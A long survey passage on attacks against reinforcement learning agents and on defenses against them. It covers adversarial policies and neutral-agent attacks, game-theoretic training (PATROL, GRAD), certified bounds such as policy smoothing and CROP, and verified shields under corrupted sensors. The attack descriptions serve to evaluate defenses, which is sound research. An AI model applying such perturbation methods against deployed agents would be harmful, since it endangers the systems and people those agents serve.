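The return always lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no attack can change it by more than 1/(1 − γ). The bound reaches that limit when *c* = (1 − γ)/2. For γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound becomes uninformative at *c* = 0.005, when the attacker decides one action in 200. At *c* = 0.3, the bound is 6,000, although the largest possible loss is 100. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1.

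A tighter bound follows from the fact that the attack has no effect until the attacker first takes control. The probability that the attacker has not taken control in the first *t* steps is (1 − *c*)*ᵗ*, and summing the rewards that could differ gives a maximum change of *c* / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − *c*))). For γ = 0.99, this is about 33 points at *c* = 0.005, which is at least informative, but about 98 points at *c* = 0.3. In a long game, even an attacker with partial control will soon get a chance to act, and this argument has to assume the worst possible outcome from then on.

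### Exact and trained best responses

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithms on Kuhn poker, a poker game with three cards, and on RoboSumo, in which simulated many-legged robots wrestle. Kuhn poker is small enough for a tree search to find the exact best response. Training against that best response lowered the victim's exploitability fastest and furthest, and the two-timescale version came close when the attacker's steps were large enough relative to the victim's.

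The theorem does not strictly cover these victims, because it assumes that policies are stored as tables and that both players see the full state. The victims were small neural networks, and the players could not see each other's cards. The finding of low exploitability doesn't depend on the theorem, though, because the game is small enough for a tree search to compute each trained network's exploitability exactly.

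Tree search is impossible in RoboSumo, so Liu and colleagues substituted an attacker trained with PPO for 20 million time steps for the best response. The table gives the attacker's score (its win rate plus half its draw rate) against victims trained to resist different control shares.

| Victim trained for | Attacker with *c* = 0.3 | Attacker with *c* = 0.7 | Attacker with *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
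| No defense | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| *c* = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| *c* = 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| *c* = 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Every defended victim did much better than the undefended one, even when the attacker had more control than the victim had trained for. Attackers also scored lower against victims trained with this method than against those trained with self-play, fictitious play (which trains against a mixture of past opponents) or equal training speeds.

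As in Go, an evenly matched game has a value of 0.5, so if both robots have the same body and start on equal terms, the 0.50 in the bottom right corner is the best result the victim could get against a perfect attacker. The victim may be almost impossible to exploit, or the PPO attacker may have missed a weakness. The 0.50 is therefore only a lower bound on what a perfect attacker would score, whereas the corresponding number for Kuhn poker is exact.

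### Attacks by neutral agents

PATROL's theorem covers only two-player games with simultaneous moves. Guo and colleagues say the guarantee does not hold for turn-based games, such as Go, and leave games between teams to future work.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) tested PATROL in a different setting, where the attackers take no direct part in the victim's task. In one StarCraft II map, the victim controls a single soldier that must kill an enemy soldier run by the game's built-in program. The attacker adds neutral soldiers that influence the fight only through the shared environment. They learn from a reward for damaging the victim and delaying its task. A second network estimates this reward from what the neutral soldiers can see.

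The attack cut an undefended victim's win rate on this map from 100% to 4%. A PATROL-trained victim did much better at first.

| PATROL-trained victim | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98% |
| Under attack | 82% |
| Under attack by retrained attackers at a different "adversarial density" | 38% |

The paper does not define adversarial density clearly, but the term apparently refers to the number of neutral attackers. On a harder map, ordinary retraining against the attackers raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL did not have that side effect on this map.

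The drop to 38% does not refute PATROL's theorem. The built-in enemy never adapts, so it can be treated as part of the environment. That leaves a two-player zero-sum game between the victim and one neutral attacker with the opposite goal. Adding attackers changes the available actions and their effects, so even a perfect equilibrium for the original game would guarantee nothing in the new one. Several coordinated attackers could count as a single player, but PATROL would have to train against that player from the start.

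This is a practical problem for roads and other open environments, where a developer can't predict how many other agents will be present. The neutral-agent paper similarly says that PATROL works only with one victim, one attacker and a defender who knows about the attacker in advance.

### Attacks that change gradually

*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar approach to attacks on observations and actions. In most research, an attacker can choose any perturbation within ε at every step, regardless of the previous one. Liang and colleagues also limit how much the perturbation can change between steps, usually to ε/5, because a strong wind from the southeast, for example, will probably not reverse a moment later. Moving from the largest push in one direction to the largest push in the other then takes ten steps.

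Robots trained with an earlier defense, WocaR-RL, reportedly kept their balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under gradual ones. Restricting attacks to gradual changes is also reported to make them more effective in some cases, because the attacker has fewer options to search through. But every gradual attack is also an ordinary attack within ε, so the strongest ordinary attack must do at least as much harm. If a gradual attack does more harm than the ordinary attacks in a test, the search for ordinary attacks missed a stronger one. A proof that covers every attack within ε would also cover the gradual ones.

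The GRAD defense keeps a growing population of victims and attackers. In each round, it plays every victim against every attacker and calculates equilibrium mixtures, one of victims and one of attackers. It then trains a new victim against the mixture of attackers and a new attacker against the mixture of victims, and adds both to the population. Training against a mixture is meant to prevent the cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the previous one but loses to an earlier one.

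Liang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a limited length and the set of actions is finite. In the worst case, the general method behind GRAD must add every deterministic policy before it stops. A problem with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ such policies, or more than 10³⁰. In practice, the method often stops much earlier.

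The proof does not cover the experiments, because they use five simulated walking robots whose actions can take any value in a range, and because PPO finds only approximate best responses. Liang and colleagues tested each robot by training new attackers against it from scratch. They repeated the training ten times and reported the run with the median robustness. They found that GRAD was more robust than earlier methods against both gradual and ordinary attacks.

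### The case for these methods

These methods aim for an equilibrium, which is the right target because, unlike the repeated retraining in Go, it accounts for opponents that nobody has trained yet. Even an approximate equilibrium may therefore remove weaknesses that ordinary retraining would leave. Guo and colleagues also observed that attackers trained against PATROL's robots no longer behaved strangely. This suggests that the robots had lost the kind of weakness that once made a runner fall over when it saw an opponent lying on the ground.

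Adversarial training of image classifiers usually provides only an empirical defense, but Liu and colleagues prove that their version of adversarial training approaches the most robust policy, at least in the tabular setting. The proof gives developers a reason to make the attacker learn faster than the victim, and the experiments with neural networks support the same choice.

Guo and colleagues compare PATROL's guarantee to those of certified defenses for image classifiers, which also can't ensure a particular accuracy in advance. But those defenses calculate a bound for each trained classifier, so its users know how much protection they have. PATROL provides no such bound, because in a large game nobody knows the exact equilibrium value or how far a particular trained victim falls short of it.

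## Certificates for neural network policies

Some methods compute a bound for each trained policy, almost always against attackers who change what the victim observes. These certificates differ in what they bound, how they measure the attacker's changes, whether they limit those changes per step or over the whole episode, and whether the result is certain or statistical.

### Bounds through a network, layer by layer

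Bounds on a network's output can cover perturbations that are too numerous to try one by one.

Suppose the train's sensor can now give any reading *r* from 0 for a clear track to 1 for an occupied one. An invented network has two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *r* − 0.2) and *h*₂ = max(0, 0.8 − *r*).

It assigns going a value of 10*h*₂ − 10*h*₁ and waiting a value of 5*h*₁ + 5*h*₂. At a reading of 0.3, going has a value of 4 and waiting has a value of 3, so an ordinary agent goes. But if the attacker can shift the reading by up to ε = 0.2, the true reading could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

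The simplest method tracks the range of each neuron. Here *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.3, and *h*₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Going is therefore worth at least 10 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.3 = 0, and waiting is worth at least 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The second bound is too low because it combines the lowest values of the two neurons, which never occur at the same reading.

A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the reading. Over this range, *h*₂ is always 0.8 − *r*. The other neuron bends at 0.2, so the method replaces it with the line 0.75(*r* − 0.2), which never lies above it. Waiting is then worth at least 5(0.65 − 0.25*r*). This bound is lowest at *r* = 0.5, where it equals 2.625.

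| Action | Value at the observed reading | Lower bound from ranges | Lower bound from lines | True lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 3 | 1.5 | 2.625 | 3 |

In a deep network, the software repeats this for each layer, and the bounds usually get looser as it goes.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses such bounds to choose actions. Its method, CARRL, picks the action with the highest guaranteed value, so it would make the train wait. It also certifies how much worse this choice could be than the best action for the true reading. Lines of the same kind give an upper bound of 7.75 on the value of going, so waiting is worse than going by at most 7.75 − 2.625 = 5.125, though the true maximum is 3.5.

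These bounds involve no sampling and cover every change within a per-step limit, which can differ between inputs. However, they apply to the network's estimates of value, not to the actual return. Everett and colleagues assume that training has made those estimates perfect. Even perfect estimates would predict the return only if the agent acts well from the next step on, which an attacker can prevent by altering later observations too.

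In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps and gets 1 point per step. An attack with ε = 0.075 cut an ordinary agent's average return from 200 to 105. CARRL restored the average to 200 when set to allow for changes of up to 0.1. But the attack, a variant of FGSM, was designed for a victim that chose actions in the ordinary way, so it was not adaptive.

Allowing for larger changes can make CARRL too cautious. In a task where the agent had to get past a moving pedestrian, a very large allowance made the agent run away and never reach its goal. Loose bounds contribute to this caution. In one example with a large allowance, the guaranteed value of an action was 0.16, while the lowest value in an exhaustive sample of the possible positions was 0.3.

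### From unchanged actions to the return

If no allowed perturbation changes the victim's action in any state it can reach, the attack has no effect on the return. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a developer can establish this by checking every step of a single run. If the environment is random, another run may reach a state that the developer hasn't checked.

This condition is stricter than necessary. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a Pong player's actions matter much less while the ball is moving away from its paddle. Requiring every action to stay the same rules out harmless changes at those moments as well as changes that would make the player miss the ball. The condition is also hard to satisfy over a long episode. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being certifiable,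 all 200 steps of a CartPole episode would be certifiable only 13% of the time.

Suppose the software can certify every step of such an episode except the 50th. The attacker may be able to change the action at that step, which would lead to states outside the recorded run. Without further analysis, the developer has to assume that the pole then falls, and the guaranteed return drops from 200 to about 50. The developer could instead follow every action the attacker could cause, but 20 uncertified steps with two possible actions each give over a million runs.

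### Adding noise to every observation

Randomized smoothing can bound the return without certifying individual actions. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before passing it to the policy. An attack shifts the center of this noise. If the shift is small compared with σ, the shifted and unshifted noise distributions overlap so much that the attack can't change any outcome's probability by much.

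The policy smoothing method of Kumar and colleagues gives the attacker a budget *B* for the whole episode. If |δₜ| is the Euclidean length of the change at step *t* (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, also called the ℓ2 norm), the attacker must keep

√(|δ₁|² + |δ₂|² + …) ≤ *B*.

It can save this budget for the moments that matter most. If an outcome has probability *p* with the noise and without an attack, its probability under any allowed attack is at least

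Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For an agent that wins 90% of its games with the noise, this gives the following guarantees.

| Attacker's budget | Guaranteed probability of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5σ | 0.78 |
| σ | 0.61 |
| 2σ | 0.24 |

The same formula was already known for image classifiers, but its proof assumed that the attacker chooses a perturbation without knowing the noise. In reinforcement learning, the victim's actions reveal something about the noise it has already added. An adaptive attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation, so the observations under attack no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution.

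The new proof first shows that the attacker gains nothing by randomizing. It then uses the fact that, with Gaussian noise, the worst case depends only on the length of a change, not its direction. An attacker can therefore use its remaining budget one step earlier without reducing the worst-case harm. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first observation, where there is no earlier noise to exploit, so the older result applies. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which an attacker does exactly as much harm as the formula allows, so nobody can improve the formula without using more information about the game.

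The method bounds an expected return by applying the formula to many outcomes. In CartPole, the expected return is the sum of the probabilities that the pole is still up at each step from 1 to 200, and the formula bounds each probability.

The probabilities without an attack come from running the noisy agent for 10,000 episodes. The resulting bounds have 95% confidence, meaning that the sampling procedure produces a valid bound at least 95% of the time, not that the agent resists 95% of attacks. Sampling also limits how large a budget the certificate can handle. Even if the agent won all 10,000 games, we could conclude only that *p* is at least 0.9997, so its guaranteed probability of winning would fall below one half at a budget of about 3.4σ.

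In CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than the return an undefended agent got under attack. The researchers also attacked the smoothed agent, using gradients averaged over 128 noise samples to account for the defense. The agent did much better than its certificate guaranteed, and they say they cannot tell whether the certificate is loose or the attack was weak. The agent acts on a single noise sample, which makes it hard to attack. A real attacker would have the same difficulty, so some of the gap may be real protection.

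The budget is small compared with most attacks on images. A Pong frame has 84 × 84 pixels, and a one-point game takes about 100 steps. Changing every pixel by one gray level (1/255 of the range from black to white) at every step uses a budget of √(84 × 84 × 100)/255, or about 3.3. To keep *B*/σ at 1, the agent would need to add noise with a standard deviation more than three times the range from black to white. An attack with ε = 15/255 per pixel, which the diffusion denoiser DP-DQN faced, would use a budget of about 49.

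The method also failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 points. The proof has to allow for games in which one early change affects every later reward, but a point in Pong depends very little on the previous one. Suppose the attacker has a budget of 0.5σ for each of 21 points. If a developer could certify each point separately, an agent that normally wins 90% of its points would be guaranteed to win 78%. The total budget for the game is 0.5σ × √21, or about 2.3σ, for which the formula guarantees only 16% for each point.

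### Three certificates in CROP

*CROP* limits the Euclidean length of the change at each step to ε. One of its certificates covers individual actions. The agent averages the network's value for each action over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the best and second-best averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no change shorter than

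(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*q*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*q*₂))

can alter the action. With σ = 0.1, *q*₁ = 0.7 and *q*₂ = 0.5, this length is about 0.026. In Pong it rises and falls in a regular pattern during play, and the paper suggests that training could concentrate on the weak moments.

Another certificate bounds the return of an agent that adds noise once per step, as in policy smoothing. If an attacker can perturb each step by up to ε, the total perturbation over *H* steps is at most ε√*H*. For 200 steps and ε = 0.1σ, this total is 1.41σ. The median return under attack is then at least the 8th percentile of the returns without an attack, because Φ(−1.41) is about 0.08. *CROP* also gives a bound on the mean, but for this attack it subtracts 113% of the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, so it guarantees nothing.

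The published proof of these two bounds treats the perturbations as a fixed list, which would exclude an attacker who reacts to the victim's actions. The percentile bound also holds against such adaptive attackers, because the policy smoothing theorem gives the same formula for them when *B* = ε√*H*.

The remaining certificate comes from the tree search, which uses the averaging agent in a deterministic environment. The paper calls the result an absolute lower bound, but the search relies on averages estimated from samples, so each step has some chance of error. If every step had 99.9% confidence, the possible errors over 1,000 steps would add up to 100% and leave no overall confidence, so a developer would have to set the confidence per step much higher.

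The paper compares its certificates with PGD attacks on nine kinds of trained agents. For some agents, the search's lower bound equals the return under PGD over a wide range of ε. If the bound is valid, no attack at those values of ε could lower the return further, even though PGD is often weaker than a learned attack. In Pong, however, the search could guarantee a nonzero return only for small ε and little noise. Some agents got the same return under attack but had very different certificates. The paper takes this as evidence that certification reveals differences that attacks miss. That may be true, but the certificates may also be looser for some networks than for others.

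### Bounds on the distribution of whole runs

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Mu et al., 2024) describes ReCePS, which uses the same kind of noise but a different calculation. ReCePS first bounds how far an attack can move the probability distribution of whole runs, then finds the lowest expected return of any distribution within that distance. This turns a search over infinitely many attacks into a convex optimization problem with a few variables. The method can handle attack budgets measured by Euclidean distance, by the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1), or by how many numbers the attacker changes (ℓ0).

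The risk-sensitive paper, from September 2026, extends this to agents that should avoid bad outcomes even at some cost to the average. It bounds

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)],

where β is negative and E is the average over runs. With β = −0.2, a certain return of 10 scores 10, while an even chance of 0 or 20 scores only 3.4. The budget covers the whole episode, in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, and the confidence is 99%.

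Its proof assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, on the grounds that the first change affects everything afterwards. That reason does not rule out an attacker doing more harm by waiting, but Kumar and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, using the whole budget at the start is at least as harmful as any other plan. Both distances the paper uses depend only on how much an attack can change the probabilities of outcomes, so its formulas should also hold for attackers who spread their budget. The printed algorithm also mistakenly takes the exponential at every step instead of once at the end, though this may be only a misprint.

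The paper reports that agents trained to avoid risk usually have better certificates, especially for large budgets, but that too much caution makes them worse. In a machine maintenance problem, for example, a cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the reading is less likely to change its decision.

For the largest budgets, though, the certificates may not measure resistance to attack. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, the noise has σ = 0.05 and the budgets go up to 1. In theory, an attack with a budget of 0.2 could reduce the probability of an outcome from 98% to 2%. At larger budgets, the certificate depends mostly on the worst returns the agent gets without an attack. A cautious agent may get better certificates at these budgets just because its returns vary less. The paper tests no attacks, so nobody can compare its certified values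 with the harm an attacker causes.

| Certificate | What it bounds | Attacker's budget | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARRL | Network's value for each action | Per step, with a limit for each input; several norms | No sampling |
| Policy smoothing | Expected return or probability of an outcome | Per episode, ℓ2 | 95% |
| CROP, actions | Size of change that leaves the action the same | Per step, ℓ2 | Set by the user |
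| CROP, noisy runs | Mean or percentile of the return | Per step, ℓ2 | Set by the user |
| CROP, tree search | Lowest return in a deterministic environment | Per step, ℓ2 | Set by the user for each step |
| ReCePS | Expected return | Per episode; ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ2 | Statistical |
| Risk-sensitive extension | Risk-averse score of the return | Per episode, ℓ1 or ℓ2 | 99% |

### Voting on messages

Most of these methods assume a limit on the size of a change, so they don't suit an attacker who replaces a teammate's message completely. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes a limit on the number of corrupted messages at each step. Each agent learns to act on a random selection of *k* messages. After deployment, the agent works out an action for every possible selection of *k* messages, then takes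 the most common action or, if actions are continuous, the median.

With ten agents, each agent receives nine messages, which gives 36 pairs for *k* = 2. If two messages are corrupt, a majority of the pairs (21) contain only honest messages, so the median must lie between two actions computed from honest pairs. With three corrupt messages, only 15 pairs are honest and the guarantee no longer holds. With nine agents, the limit is also two. The paper's headline condition, that fewer than half the messages are corrupt, is enough only for *k* = 1. Ten agents could then tolerate four corrupt messages, but each decision would use only one message at a time.

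For discrete actions, the guarantee depends on how strongly the messages agree. Two corrupt messages out of nine affect 15 pairs, so an action with at least 16 votes must have a vote from at least one uncorrupted pair. With three corrupt messages, it needs 22 votes. The agent can check the vote count at each step, but a developer can't be sure before deployment that an action will get enough votes.

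If the condition holds throughout, the return is at least the worst the agent could get by acting on honest selections. This bound has no statistical error as long as the agent checks every selection. The guarantee is weaker for continuous actions, because an action between two safe ones can be dangerous. If one honest pair suggests steering left around an obstacle and another suggests steering right, driving straight into it is still consistent with the guarantee.

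Sun and colleagues tested the defense with *k* = 2 in a game where nine agents collect food and a simulation where ten agents manage inventory. They trained attackers by reinforcement learning to minimize the victim's reward, which is a harder test than most reactive defenses have been given. With one or two corrupt messages, the victim did about as well as it did without an attack. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but the victim still did better than undefended and adversarially trained agents.

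### Opponents who change the true state

An adversarial policy changes the true state without altering any observation or message, so it can defeat a victim that has any of these certificates. Its observation perturbation is zero, which is within every budget.

In policy smoothing, *p* depends on the opponent. A certificate for Pong starts from 10,000 episodes against the game's built-in player. If the agent wins 90% of those but only 5% against a new opponent, the guarantees calculated from 90% don't apply to the new games. The developer could run another 10,000 episodes against that opponent, but the result would cover only that opponent.

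Bounds on a network's values have a different weakness, because the values can be wrong in unfamiliar states. During the cyclic attack, for example, tight bounds around KataGo's estimates would have certified a near-certain win just before KataGo lost.

Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL against hostile behavior. In their pedestrian task, they made the other agent steer toward the victim's expected position, with varying persistence. CARRL treated the other agent's position as uncertain, although the victim saw it perfectly. As a result, the victim kept a greater distance and had fewer collisions. Reward improved less than it did with corrupted observations. The method also gives no guarantee against such an opponent, because the network learned its value estimates among agents that never tried to cause a collision.

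## What the verified model leaves out

Even a correct proof may not apply to a real system if the model of that system is inaccurate. The collision probability of 0.02 for the single-track train, for example, depends on a number that somebody would have to estimate on a real railway. The model would also have to accurately represent the sensor a real train uses to detect the track and the physical chip that runs its network.

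### Where the probabilities come from

Developers usually write environment models in a language like PRISM's, where each line gives a condition, the changes that can follow and the probability of each. The probabilities come from expert knowledge, logs or experiments. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. The chance that the robot's arm picks up the coat depends on the lighting and the position of the peg, so developers have to estimate it from preliminary tests. If someone later moves the peg, the estimate and the proof that relies on it may no longer hold.

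Small samples can also mislead. Suppose the railway watches 100 crossings and never sees another train enter from the far end. If the true probability is 0.02, this happens about 13% of the time. A developer who put the observed rate of 0 into the model could prove that the train never collides in the model, even though a real train could.

An interval avoids this mistake. With no entries in 100 crossings, the 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.036, which includes the true value. With 200 entries in 10,000 crossings, it narrows to a range from 0.017 to 0.023. A model checker that supports intervals uses the most harmful value in the range.

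Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters for shields, which are run-time filters that block unsafe actions. They built shields from intervals and from single estimates, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With small or moderate samples, the single-estimate shields often missed the safety requirement, although their agents earned high rewards. The interval shields met it, but their agents earned less until there was more data. In one version of the game Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The researchers measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time, too few to detect a small probability of failure, so the main support for the interval shields is the researchers' proof.

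Intervals correct for having too little data, but not for data that misrepresents the system. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took their samples from a simulator, so the guarantee would hold for a real system only if the simulator were accurate. Similarly, data from ordinary traffic wouldn't support a guarantee against a hostile driver.

A confidence interval also can't rule out an event that never occurred in the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deal with this by assuming either that the developer already knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum were 0.01, the chance of a thousand samples missing a given transition would be less than 1 in 20,000. But someone has to choose the minimum, and a dangerous fault may be rarer. A missing transition can matter more than an inaccurate probability, as in the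 earlier example of an attacker who could add new transitions.

### Cameras and object detectors

Nobody can list every image a camera might produce in a given state, so developers often replace the camera and its perception network with a table of error rates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose these rates so that the model is unlikely to overstate the system's safety.

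In the example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes when an object detector detects it. The method divides the distance to the obstacle into bins, counts how often the detector succeeded in each bin, and calculates a confidence interval for each success rate. It widens every interval because the chance of detection can change within a bin. To estimate that change, it fits a smooth curve to all the data and takes the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in the bin. The model checker PRISM combines the intervals with a model of the car's motion and computes the lowest and highest probabilities that the car stops in time.

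One test used an artificial detector whose chance of success falls from 0.62 at 30 meters to 0.38 at 40 meters. If it detects the obstacle in 50 of 100 images from this distance bin, the 95% confidence interval for its average chance of success runs from 0.40 to 0.60, which misses the true values at both ends of the bin. Widening the interval on each side by the difference between those values gives about 0.15 to 0.85, which covers the whole bin but is much less precise. Narrower bins need less widening, but each contains fewer images, so the intervals are wider to begin with.

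The researchers also tested the method with the detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. They built the model from 181,000 detection results collected in 500 runs at 6 meters per second. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 meters from the obstacle at 20 meters per second. It crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the true crash probability. The full method's range was consistent with this result for every bin width. Without the widening, the range was valid only for narrow bins, and a model that used single estimates was wrong for every width.

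The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve never understates how much the chance of detection changes within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues state this assumption and say that it largely held in their case studies. The confidence intervals also treat the images as independent, but consecutive images from one run look very similar, so the 181,000 results from 500 runs contain less information than 181,000 independent results would.

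All the images show one red Toyota Prius in one simulator, with no attacker, which is a more serious limit for security. Someone who alters the images could push the chance of detection far outside the intervals. To cover this attack, the model would need bounds on the detector's output for every image the attacker is allowed to produce, like those Wu and colleagues computed for their driving agents.

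### Policies that choose at random

A model can also represent the agent inaccurately. Many trained policies choose at random among several actions, but COOL-MC originally checked them as if they always took the most likely one.

Suppose the single-track train has learned to wait at an occupied track with probability 0.9 each minute and go with probability 0.1. It still always goes when the track is clear. If a developer checks only the likeliest actions, the probability of a collision is 0.02. For the policy that actually runs, it satisfies

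*x* = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5*x* + 0.5 × 0.02),

so *x* is about 0.20, ten times as high.

Gross and Spieker's method follows every action with a nonzero probability and weights its outcomes by that probability. They compared the two ways of checking a policy on three small games.

| Property | Probability, likeliest actions | Probability, actual policy | States, likeliest actions | States, actual policy |
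|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 123 | 496 |
| Freeway: returns to the start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 21 | 272 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 | 40,960 |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 | 15,625 |

Three of the four probabilities are the same, but in Crazy Climber the shortcut changes the probability of a collision from 1.0 to 0. The 1.0 may make the policy sound more dangerous than it is, because the property has no time limit. A policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of colliding at each step will collide if it plays forever, but it has only about a 10% chance of colliding within 100 steps. The probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps would be more informative here.

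Checking the actual, randomized policy takes longer. For Avoidance, the time rose from 1.5 seconds to 1,325 seconds. In all four cases, the randomized policy could reach every state in the full model, probably because its network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero. This removed the main advantage of checking a trained policy, which is that the policy normally reaches only some of the states.

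A developer could instead deploy the version that always takes the most likely action, so that the running system matches the one in the proof. But randomness may be part of the defense against an opponent. In the game with two trains, the victim that goes with probability 1/11 each minute has the lowest possible worst-case loss. Its most likely action is to wait, so without randomness it would never cross if the hostile train never entered.

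### Shields with corrupted sensors

A shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 trials, yet a verifier found inputs on which each would behave unsafely. In another test, the same agents had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and 0% with one. The shield changed at most 11% of their actions, but it had to check all of them, which made the system at least 31 times slower. Corsi and colleagues reduce this slowdown by turning the shield off for inputs on which a verifier has proved the policy safe.

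The guarantee depends on knowing the true state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, consider a shield that allows an action only if the agent could afterward keep its probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps to λ or less. They prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state in *n* steps is then at most

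1 − (1 − λ)*ⁿ*,

which is 0.26 for λ = 0.01 and 30 steps. The theorem assumes that the agent always sees its state correctly and that the shield never blocks every action.

Suppose the railway adds a shield that stops the train from going when the track is occupied. If the shield uses the same sensor as the policy, the earlier attack with ε = 0.6 makes both treat an occupied track as clear, and the train still collides. The shield's proof is correct, but it assumes that the shield has accurate information about whether the track is occupied.

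One remedy is to make the perception network output a set of possible states instead of a single guess. Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose the size of these sets, so that a set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. If the set for the train contains both "occupied" and "clear", the train waits.

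This works only if the images the agent sees in use come from the same distribution as those used to choose the sets, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution. Even without an attacker, the shield changes which states the agent visits and therefore which images it sees. According to the paper's abstract, the shield provides safety guarantees despite perception errors, but the main text leaves the proofs of both guarantees, for a single action and for a whole run, to future work.

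In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) prove a guarantee for whole runs. Their shield tracks how likely each state is, given everything the agent has observed and done. Because the sensor's error rates are only estimates, the shield keeps a range for each probability.

For example, suppose the probability of being in state 1 rather than state 2 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then gives a reading that occurs with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is at least

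(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and at most about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires a 60% chance of safety blocks it, because 0.54 is too low.

If the shield requires a chance of at least β at every step, and an allowed action keeps the system safe with probability at least γ, the system stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (βγ)*ᴴ*. This guarantee holds only if the intervals contain the true error rates. It also weakens quickly as *H* grows. With β = 0.95, the highest value in the tests, and γ = 1, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%.

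Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield against the most harmful error rates they could find within the intervals. The table compares this shield with one that uses single estimates, on a simulated taxiing aircraft and an agent that avoids obstacles. Each row uses the threshold with the fewest failures over 200 runs. A run is stuck if the shield blocks every action.

| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
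|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Single estimates | 37.5% | 14.0% | 48.5% |
| Taxiing | Intervals | 27.0% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Obstacles | Single estimates | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Obstacles | Intervals | 8% | 78% | 14% |

The interval shield had fewer failures but also finished fewer runs, and the difference between 12% and 8% could be due to chance. In a separate taxiing comparison, the conformal shield's safest setting failed in 15.5% of runs and got stuck in 84%, so it almost never finished. Getting stuck may be acceptable for a train, which can usually stop and wait for a human, but not for an aircraft in flight. The interval shield also required too much computation for the two larger benchmarks, one of which had only 82 states.

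These error rates come from ordinary data, so they don't describe a deliberate attack. A sensor that misreads an occupied track 1% of the time in normal use misreads it every time if an attacker lowers every reading enough. The true error rate is then far outside the interval, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Control engineers have designed filters for this case. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, assume an attacker who knows everything and can make several of a system's sensors give any reading. Their filter works out every state consistent with past measurements and uses this set to keep the system safe. Suppose the railway has three track sensors and its operators know that an attacker controls at most one. If two sensors show the track as occupied and one shows it as clear, the track must be occupied. If there are only two sensors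 and they disagree, either could be right, so the train has to wait.

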